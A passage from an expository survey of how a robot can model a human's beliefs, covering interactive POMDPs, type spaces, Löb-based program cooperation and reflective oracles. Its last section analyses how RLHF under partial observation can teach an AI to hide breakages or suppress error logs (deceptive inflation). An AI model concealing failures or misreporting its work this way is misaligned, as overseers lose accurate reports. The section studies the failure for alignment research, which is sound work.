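After each step, R uses every model of H to predict what H did, and then predicts how the kitchen changed. It works out what H would have observed and updates the beliefs inside each model. It then gives more weight to the pairs that best fit its own observations. R can't read H's beliefs, and it can influence them only through things that H can observe.

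Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example has two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure, because at that point

$$0.9\times10-0.1\times100=-1,$$

which is the cost of listening. With two agents, opening either door places the tiger at random again. Each agent also hears creaks that indicate, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has opened a door. An agent that has heard two growls from the left must therefore consider whether the other agent opened a door between them, which depends on what the other agent has heard.

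### Why the nesting has to stop

H may have beliefs about R, including beliefs about R's beliefs about H, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that no program can exactly compute the behaviour of agents with infinitely nested beliefs. They therefore build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent, and each further level adds models from the level below.

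If each level contains at most M models, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. The two-world diagram for the moved cup did not need such a limit.

Because R stops at a finite level, it may mispredict someone who reasons more deeply than it can represent. Raising the level postpones this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent with no such limit would have to model another agent that is modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to the halting problem, in which no program can decide for every program whether it will stop.

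Bayesian theory of mind describes a level-1 observer watching a level-0 agent. It is insufficient for the story in which H secretly watches through the window, because R then needs a model of the guest that contains a model of H.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by sampling beliefs at each level, but do not reduce the number of possible plans. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training AI agents to work with people, stops at level 2, where the robot models a human who adapts to simpler partners.

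Modellers can also write nested reasoning as a program. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a language called memo for this. In its example, Zoe hopes to run into Ali at a bar. After meeting him at one, she updates her guess about where he works and uses it to choose a bar the next day. A single Bayesian network, the usual diagram of probabilistic dependencies, can't represent this because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes within the model.

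### Probabilities for sentences about belief

The formula $B_H$ In(cup, drawer) is either true or false at a possible world, but R may not know which world is actual. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, join the two approaches by using logic to define what the sentence means and inverse planning to judge how likely it is. If the observer gives weight $w_i$ to the i-th hypothesis about H's goal and beliefs, with weights adding up to 1, then

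$$P(B_H\varphi\mid\text{actions})=\sum_i w_i\,[\varphi\text{ is true in the belief state of hypothesis }i],$$

where the bracket is 1 if φ is true there and 0 if not.

In one experiment, 100 people watched a player move through a maze and collect keys from closed boxes to reach a gem. They rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.64 for an observer who knew what was in every box and applied logic alone. The player also knew what was in every box, so the experiment didn't test false beliefs.

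The model fit people's ratings best under the assumption that they start by giving each statement a 50% chance of being true. H's walk to the drawer would then make "H believes the cup is in the drawer" about 90% likely, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90. With R's actual starting estimate, the probability was 51%. People's ratings seem to reflect how strongly the behaviour supports a statement more than how probable the statement is overall. A robot that copied these ratings when deciding whether to speak would be overconfident that H knew about the move.

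A second paper, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), covers players who are uncertain or mistaken. It defines belief words by minimum probabilities, fitted to people's ratings:

| Statement | Minimum probability H gives to φ |
|---|---|
| H believes φ | 0.75 |
| H thinks φ is likely | 0.70 |
| H thinks φ might be true | 0.20 |
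| H is certain of φ | 0.95 |

If H gives 80% to the cupboard and 20% to the drawer, H believes the cup is in the cupboard and also thinks it might be in the drawer. Both can't be true under the possible-worlds definition, where believing something means ruling out every alternative. With thresholds, people also needn't believe everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. H could give 80% to each of two unrelated facts, and so believe each one, but give only 64% to both being true, and so not believe they are both true. H would still believe everything that follows from any single belief, however hard that is to work out. Ying and colleagues say their model leaves out people's limited ability to work out logical consequences.

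The fitted thresholds can't show that people require a lower probability for "believes" than for "is certain". The model built each starting belief by placing three equal shares of probability on possible arrangements of the keys, and the player's observations could only eliminate shares. A statement's probability could therefore only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95 all required a probability of 1.

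Across 20 mazes, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed the player's beliefs were always true. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 0.52 at best, but this is weak evidence about how current models would perform. The method's main drawback is that it checks every combination of goal, arrangement and belief. There are 220 ways to place three shares among ten possible arrangements, and 171,700 ways among 100. The largest mazes took about 20 seconds per action.

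### Sampling what the human may have seen

These models need a programmer to list the possible situations in advance. A robot with a camera could instead learn to generate them. Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, trained neural networks to do this in three steps:

1. Generate complete scenes that fit the robot's partial view.
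2. Generate what the human would see of each scene from their position.
3. Feed those views into a copy of the robot's own belief model to estimate what the human believes.

In one test, a simulated human sees whether a drill is in the left or right box and then walks away. The robot can't see into the boxes, and may swap them. If it does, it has to represent the human's now false belief about where the drill is without knowing the location itself. Simpler networks tended to produce a blurry average of the possible scenes, and failed to predict the false belief when the boxes were swapped. LEAPT did better because it used separate variables for what the robot can and can't see, and learned to generate several sharp alternatives for the hidden part.

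Twelve people later took part in two other tasks in virtual reality, and LEAPT again beat the simpler networks. Chen and colleagues scored its predictions against what a rational person would believe given what the participants had said, so the study didn't measure the participants' beliefs independently. LEAPT also must be given the human's position, and it assumes that the human forms beliefs in the same way as the robot.

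Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026), in *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, learn the perspective shift itself, as a function from the robot's belief to the other agent's. A *Schrödinger bridge* takes a starting distribution, a final distribution and a model of how things normally change, and finds the random process that connects the two distributions while departing as little as possible from normal change. In symbols, it minimises

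$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P_{\bar T}\,\|\,\mathbb P_{\dot T}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad p_0=b_0,\ p_n=b_n,$$

where $\dot T$ is the normal process, $\bar T$ the adjusted one, and KL measures how far their paths differ. During training, the robot's own belief is $b_0$ and examples of beliefs from another position supply $b_n$. A network learns the adjustments, so that in use it can estimate the other agent's belief without being given $b_n$.

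Alcedo and colleagues tested this estimate of the other agent's belief on a simulated robot that had to follow the agent through a grid without colliding with it or losing sight of it. In preliminary results, the robot using the estimate learned faster and scored higher than one that received the agent's true current belief but no history. This shows that the estimate helped the robot follow the agent, but not that it was accurate, since the true belief helped less. They also assume that the other agent perceives and acts as the robot does.

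Language models can supply some of these parts. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a human building partner would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the human did. According to the survey in *Who Knows What* (2026), AutoToM automatically chooses which mental variables to include.

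### People who don't plan like this

A long-standing objection is that people have been poor at maximising expected reward in many psychology experiments. Baker and colleagues reply that walking to food is an old and familiar kind of task, which people may plan efficiently. They add that even where people plan badly, they may assume that others plan well, so the model could be right about how observers judge others.

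The second reply helps a psychologist more than a robot. R needs to know what H believes, and an observer who overestimates H's rationality will make the same mistakes as the people it imitates. Suppose R starts with a 50% chance that H saw the move, and H goes to the cupboard. With the earlier numbers, R becomes 95% sure that H missed it. But if H goes to the cupboard out of habit half the time even after seeing the move, the correct figure is 64%:

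$$\frac{0.5\times0.90}{0.5\times0.90+0.5\times0.50}\approx0.64.$$

Lowering β doesn't fix this, because β makes all inferior actions more likely, whereas a habit favours one of them.

Other researchers replace the ideal planner with a limited one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a demonstrator intends by inverting a planner that can be imperfect at both choosing steps and carrying out movements. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers a person's limits, such as how many steps ahead they plan. It also cites work on inferring biases in what people pay attention to. Learning only what reward a person is pursuing generally can't reveal these limits.

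Each added limit also gives R another explanation for the same action. H might now go to the cupboard because of a false belief, a wish for a plate or a habit, and R can't tell which from one visit. R can learn more from situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. If H puts the cup in the drawer, is asked for it a minute later and still goes to the cupboard, R has good evidence of a habit.

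## Two reasoners who each model the other

While R works out what H believes, H may be working out what R believes. If H glimpsed R moving the cup, H may wait to see whether R mentions it, which depends on what R thinks H saw. Interactive POMDPs cut this regress off at a chosen depth. Game theorists have also described it without a cut-off, though logicians have found where such descriptions fail.

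### Sorting the possibilities

In game theory, an agent's knowledge often takes the form of an *information partition*. The modeller lists the ways things might be and puts them in the same group if the agent can't tell them apart. Suppose there are three:

- w1: R moved the cup and H saw it.
- w2: R moved the cup and H missed it.
- w3: R left the cup alone.

R knows what it did but not whether H saw, so R's groups are {w1, w2} and {w3}. H's groups are {w1} and {w2, w3}. An *event* E is a set of these states. With Πᵢ(w) for i's group at state w, the possible-worlds definition of knowledge becomes

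$$K_i(E)=\{w : \Pi_i(w)\subseteq E\}.$$

Let E = {w1, w2} be the event that the cup has moved. At w1, both R and H know E. But H knows E only at w1, and R can't tell w1 from w2, so R doesn't know that H knows E.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) used partitions to define common knowledge. The test is to merge overlapping groups from either reasoner's partition until none overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the proof that E is common knowledge at w exactly when the merged group containing w lies inside E. Here R's {w1, w2} overlaps H's {w2, w3}, so the merged group contains all three states and the move is not common knowledge. If R and H could plainly see each other throughout, w2 would be impossible, and the move would be common knowledge at w1.

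Aumann also proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event. Suppose it is common knowledge that R gives the event probability q. Then R gives it q in each of R's groups inside the merged group, so its probability across the merged group is also q. If H's probability is common knowledge too, the same calculation applies to it, and it must equal q because H and R started from the same probabilities. So if H and R still disagree about where the cup is once their estimates are common knowledge, they started from different probabilities or at least one of them isn't updating correctly.

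Partitions represent only knowledge, so they can't express H's false belief. At w2, H merely doesn't know that the cup has moved. Adding probabilities fixes this, because H can then give w3 a probability of 1 while w2 stays in the same group.

### A whole hierarchy in one type

John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) analyses games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs, such as a price war between two firms that don't know each other's costs. A firm's best price depends on what it expects its rival's costs to be, on what it expects the rival to expect about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoids writing out these nested probability distributions by giving each player a *type*, which stands for all of that player's private information.

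The modeller describes each type by its beliefs about the other player's type. Those types have beliefs about the first player's type in turn, so the higher orders follow automatically. As Siniscalchi (2007) points out in *Epistemic Game Theory*, Harsanyi noted that the method isn't limited to beliefs about payoffs. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) presents, a function λᵢ assigns to each of player i's types a probability distribution over the other player's types and actions:

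$$\lambda_i : T_i\to\Delta(T_j\times S_j).$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of i's types, $S_j$ is the set of actions open to the other player, j, and Δ means "the set of probability distributions over".

In the kitchen example, R and H each have two types. An informed H thinks the cup is in the drawer, and an uninformed H thinks it is in the cupboard. A wary R suspects H may have seen the move, and a confident R doesn't.

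| Type | Beliefs about the other party |
|---|---|
| Wary R | 50%: H is informed and will go to the drawer. 50%: H is uninformed and will go to the cupboard. |
| Confident R | 100%: H is uninformed and will go to the cupboard. |
| Informed H | 20%: R moved the cup and is wary. 80%: R moved the cup and is confident. |
| Uninformed H | 100%: R left the cup alone and is confident. |

Suppose R is wary and H is informed. The table gives their first-order beliefs directly. R thinks there is a 50% chance that H will go to the drawer, and H is certain that R moved the cup. Replacing each type in a row with that type's first-order beliefs gives the second-order beliefs. R thinks there is a 50% chance that H is certain the cup has moved. H thinks there is an 80% chance that R is certain H will go to the cupboard, and a 20% chance that R is evenly split. Repeating the replacement gives R's third-order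 belief that H is equally likely to be 80% or 100% sure that R is certain H will go to the cupboard. The four rows determine beliefs of every order, whereas storing each order separately would require a new record at each depth.

The table pairs each type with an action because R needs to know whether H's action makes sense given H's beliefs. Suppose the table listed only two separate probabilities, R's 50% that H is informed and R's 50% that H goes to the drawer. These would also fit an R who expects an informed H to go to the cupboard and an uninformed H to go to the drawer.

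Harsanyi mostly assumed that every type's beliefs come from one probability distribution shared by all players, a *common prior*. The table violates this assumption. A wary R gives 50% to H being uninformed, so a common prior would have to give some probability to R being wary while H is uninformed. An uninformed H would then have to give some probability to R being wary, but in the table it gives this 0%. The same argument applies to the original story. If R knows it moved the cup and gives any chance to H having missed this, then under a common prior H can be wrongly 99% sure that the cup is still in the cupboard, but not 100% sure. Harsanyi extended the theory to players without a common prior, and a modeller who wants H to be certain and mistaken needs that extension.

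### Trying to include every belief

The table has no type of R that is sure H saw the move. A modeller can add one, but each new type of R gives H something else to have beliefs about. This growth is easier to follow with a stronger notion than belief. A type believes a statement if the statement is true in every state the type considers possible. It *assumes* the statement if the statement is also false in every other state, so an assumption is the strongest statement a type believes.

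If we ignore actions, R could have three types, one for each set of H's types that R might consider possible: the informed type, the uninformed type, or both. Those three types form seven non-empty sets, so H needs seven types to assume each of them, and R then needs 127. Infinitely many types wouldn't help, because any set has more subsets than members. But players might need beliefs only about sets they can describe, and a language with a countable vocabulary can describe only countably many sets, so counting alone doesn't rule out a model that contains all of those beliefs.

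Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, published in 2006, ruled it out with one sentence:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Ann believes Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is true, so in her view Bob is right and she doesn't believe his assumption is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is false, so in her view Bob is wrong and she does believe his assumption is wrong. Both cases are contradictory, so Ann and Bob can't have these beliefs.

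The formal proof replaces "wrong" with something a model can express. Write $P_A(x,y)$ for "Ann in state x considers Bob's state y possible", and $P_B(y,x)$ for the reverse. Bob's picture of Ann is wrong if it leaves out the state she is actually in. "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" becomes

$$D(x)=\forall y\,\big[P_A(x,y)\to\neg P_B(y,x)\big].$$

Suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

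1. If D is true at x₀, take any state y₀ of Bob's that Ann considers possible. (The model requires that there be at least one.) By D, Bob in y₀ rules out x₀. But Bob in y₀ assumes D, so he considers possible every state where D is true, and x₀ is one of them. This is a contradiction.
2. If D is false at x₀, then Ann considers possible some y₀ in which Bob considers x₀ possible. Bob in y₀ assumes D, so D is true in every state he considers possible, including x₀. This is a contradiction too.

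The argument has the same structure as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, except that the self-reference is split between two people.

Earlier, the sentence "The cup is in the drawer and you don't believe it" became false as soon as H believed that the cup was there. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) considers whether Ann's predicament is another such case. It fits a generalised definition, but Ann can't have the belief because of the self-reference it shares with Russell's paradox.

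### What the theorem rules out

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in at least one state, the other player has a state in which they assume it. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which uses "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe the players' states and what each considers possible. In every model, at least one of a few short statements is true in some state but never assumed by the other player. These statements include "Bob rules out nothing", "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing" and D.

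The theorem allows R and H to model each other, and even to do so at every depth. It says only that no single model contains every belief they could describe in that language. A modeller who asks for less can have a complete model:

| Requirement | Is there such a model? |
|---|---|
| Each player can assume every possible first-order statement about the other | no |
| Each player can assume every possible statement about the other that avoids "not" | yes |
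| Each player can assume every possible statement about the other's non-belief facts | yes, with enough states |
| Each player can believe every possible statement about the other | yes |
| Ann can assume every possible statement about Bob, with no such demand on Bob | yes |

The language without "not" still contains "believes" and "assumes", so it can express much of the players' reasoning. It can't express D, but it can express the opposite, that Ann considers possible a Bob who considers her possible. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) explains why "not" matters. If the model contained the states needed for the argument, every way of transforming statements would leave at least one statement's truth value unchanged. This contradicts the fact that "not" changes the truth value of every statement. The paper also extends the argument to longer chains, in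 which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something.

Replacing "assume" with "believe" makes the requirement easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Brandenburger and Keisler construct a model in which each of Ann's types considers only one state of Bob's possible, so each type believes everything that is true of that state and is never in doubt. They leave open whether a model could be complete in the original sense for a language that has "believes" but not "assumes".

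### Programs that read each other's code

Self-reference can also help two reasoners reach agreement. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more point by defecting, so players who choose independently both defect and get 1 instead of 2. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are programs and can read each other's source code before choosing.

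A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. A program could instead run the other program's code to see what it does, but if both do this, neither finishes.

*FairBot* cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

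The answer comes from *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ". By this theorem, if the axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ. So the axioms can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when they can prove φ itself, which is surprising because the statement sounds harmless for any φ.

The standard proof assumes that the axioms prove □φ → φ. It then uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".

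1. If ψ has a proof, then so does the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ also has one, because a program can check the proof of ψ and turn the check into a proof.
3. Putting these together, if ψ has a proof, so does φ. In symbols, □ψ → □φ.
4. By the starting assumption, □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so the axioms have now proved ψ. That gives □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

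Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so the axioms prove

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Box A\to B\ \text{ and }\ \Box B\to A &&\text{from the two programs' code}\\
&(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B) &&\text{combining these}\\
&\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B) &&\text{a proof of both is a proof of each}\\
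&\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B) &&\text{from the last two lines}\\
&A\wedge B &&\text{by Löb's theorem.}
\end{aligned}$$

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The derivation depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

The outcome depends on the programs searching for proofs of cooperation. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, they defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same derivation with "cooperates" replaced by "defects" throughout.

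FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* adds a second test, which is that the other program must provably defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. For the second test, it needs the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof of cooperation, and showing that no such proof exists requires this axiom.

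An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks all proofs up to some length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Such a search may still be far too slow to be practical.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the unlimited version to show that neither player gains by replacing its FairBot with another program. If the remaining FairBot cooperates with the replacement, the replacement also cooperates and gets 2. Otherwise, FairBot defects and the replacement gets at most 1.

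### Why an ideal reasoner has no room for an equal

FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its opponent, but an ideal Bayesian agent must work out what each of its actions would lead to in every possible world. If the world contains another such agent, this includes what that agent will do.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to show why two deterministic programs can't always predict each other. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players have unlimited computing power and each can predict the other. If the first shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails, but the first predicts that and shows tails as well. No pair of choices makes both predictions right.

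More computing power doesn't solve this. Even if the agents had an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports what any program with access to the same device will output, a program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite, making the report wrong. The usual remedy is to let an oracle report only on weaker machines. Benya Fallenstein (2014) explains in *Topological truth predicates* that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, avoids the contradiction this way. But this also means that AIXI can't model a world containing another AIXI.

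A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. It answers questions about whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the oracle says yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above ½, the oracle would have to say yes every time, making x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were below ½, the oracle would have to say no every time, making x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction. Only x = ½ is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that is consistent in this way for all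 such questions at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities the actions would lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the oracle says yes. With expected utilities of 0.8 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 0, the probability is 0.75 and the agent takes action 1. In Matching Pennies, each agent ends up choosing heads half the time. The other then does equally well with either choice, the probability is exactly ½, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

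More generally, agents of this kind always play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle's random answers determine which one they play. They both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, as Benya Fallenstein confirmed in a comment on the 2014 post. Each agent treats the other's choice as fixed when comparing its own actions, whereas FairBot's choice depends on what the other program does.

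Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to model agents that learn about each other. A Bayesian learner can learn to predict an opponent if it gives the opponent's actual strategy nonzero probability from the start. When the opponent is also a Bayesian learner, this requires a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large set of this kind, and several impossibility results followed. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set that contains every computable strategy. A program can approximate the strategies in the set ever more closely, but it can't compute how large the remaining error is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this work to agents that also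 have to predict themselves, and offers an alternative to the oracle.

### When one of the two is a person

Type spaces are the easiest of these tools to use with a human, because R needs only estimates of what H might believe. R could start with the table above and adjust its probabilities as it watches H. But a type has beliefs of every order, and a real person has probably never considered what R thinks H thinks R expects. The deeper levels come from how the table is built, so R shouldn't base a decision on them without other evidence. R also shouldn't assume a common prior, since that would mean H could never be certain of something R knows to be false.

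The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem matters less for a kitchen robot. R can have a complete set of possible assumptions about H as long as H doesn't need a complete set about R, and fetching a cup doesn't require one. Trouble is more likely to come from ordinary omissions, such as leaving out the possibility that R is sure H saw the move. Models of unawareness deal with possibilities that someone has left out.

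FairBot would defect against any human H, however trustworthy, because H has no source code from which FairBot could prove that H will cooperate. FairBot could be changed to cooperate when it is 90% sure that H will, but Löb's theorem is about proofs and gives no guarantee for probabilities. If R and H both follow this rule, they will cooperate when each already expects the other to, and defect when neither does. Proofs about R could still be useful to H. For example, if engineers prove that R always mentions an object it has moved, H can rely on that without R having to prove anything about H.

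Reflective oracles require both parties to consult the same oracle, and H has none. Without one, R has no reason to expect H to play an equilibrium. Suppose R wins at Matching Pennies when the coins match, and H shows heads 60% of the time. R wins half the rounds if it plays the equilibrium strategy and 60% if it always shows heads. But H may notice and switch to tails, so R also needs to estimate how far ahead H is thinking. Models with a limited number of levels provide that estimate.

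## When the human judges the AI from a partial view

So far R has needed H's viewpoint to predict H, help H or play against H. H's viewpoint also matters if R learns from H's judgements. Suppose R breaks the cup while tidying and pushes the pieces to the back of the drawer. H comes back to a tidy kitchen, falsely believes that nothing is broken, and praises R. If R learns from praise, it will learn to hide breakages.

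### A goal that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning what a person wants as a game in which a human H and a robot R get the same reward. The reward for a step is $r(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the players' actions, and $\theta$ describes H's preferences. The next state is $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$. Only H knows $\theta$. R has a probability distribution over $\theta$, which it updates by watching H act.

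In their example, H makes two office supplies and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples. An H who ignored R would make two staples, worth 1.02. R would learn only that H prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If H instead makes one of each, H loses 0.02 but shows R that the two are about equally valuable, and R makes 50 of each, worth 50. With the best pair of strategies, H makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The shared reward makes this teaching worthwhile, so it doesn't have to be programmed into H.

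The game models H's values but not H's beliefs about the world. Both players see the whole state and each other's actions, so H would see the cup break. This assumption also keeps the computation manageable. Since θ is the only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the human's full information to solve it with exponentially less computation.

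Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give both players partial views in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They show that H can still form accurate probabilities about the state if H knows R's policy, the rule R uses to choose actions. If H knows that R hides breakages, H will be suspicious of a tidy kitchen, so the hiding leaves H less certain but doesn't mislead H.

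Even a robot that shares H's goals may have reason to hide something, so a designer can't treat every concealment as a sign of bad goals. Suppose two cupboards are open, each with a cup in it, and R knows that one cup has a crack H can't see. R could shut the door on that cup. H could no longer see it, but an H who knows R's habits would understand to take the other. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best policy sometimes requires individual actions that hide information in this way. They also find that R may withhold information so that H's choice reveals H's preferences, or because H makes more mistakes when there is more to consider.

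### Rating what seems to have happened

People who train language models don't usually know the model's policy, which changes during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person compares pairs of behaviours, a program fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the AI learns to maximise that function. The standard method assumes the person saw everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the person saw only part of what happened.

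Let $\vec s$ be the full history of what happened and $O(\vec s)$ the part the human sees. From that part, the human forms a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind it. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the functions are

$$\begin{aligned}
G(\vec s)&=\textstyle\sum_t r(s_t)&&\text{the true return}\\
G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)&=\textstyle\sum_{\vec v}\,b(\vec v\mid O(\vec s))\,G(\vec v)&&\text{the return as the human judges it.}
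\end{aligned}$$

For a policy π, $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over the histories the policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The human prefers one history to another with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where d is the difference between their judged returns and β measures how consistently the human picks the better one. A program that fits these choices on the assumption that the human saw everything learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and the AI then learns to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

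In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The human reads only the log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. If the log shows nothing about CUDA, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the human thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

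| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log contains about CUDA | True return | Judged return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | success message | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| no attempt | nothing | 1 | −2 |

The human scores the silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding a failure is the worst outcome in the table, but the human rates it above reporting one, and with β = 1 prefers it 88% of the time. The human would stop preferring the silent log to the error message only if they put the chance of a hidden failure at 5/6 or more.

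### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Whether hiding errors pays overall depends on how often the installation works and how suspicious the human is. These are the average returns for two settings:

| Policy after installing the drivers | True, 50% success | Judged, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Judged, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
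| try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With a 50% success rate and 50% suspicion, the agent should attempt the task and report any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They measure the human's average overestimate of the return, $\overline{E}^+$, and average underestimate, $\overline{E}^-$. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its $\overline{E}^+$ and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher than those of the truly best policy. Hiding errors raises $\overline{E}^+$ from 0 to 1.5 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 3.5 to 4.5.

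Suppose the installation that follows the drivers has a 10% chance of success, and the human is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, but it learns to attempt the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy lowers $\overline{E}^-$ by acting in a way that also lowers the true return. Here $\overline{E}^-$ falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

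At a 10% success rate, RLHF won't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the human is. Trying and hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a much better log.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the human's view depends only on the state, without random noise, any policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one must show at least one of these two failures. The reason is that

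$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

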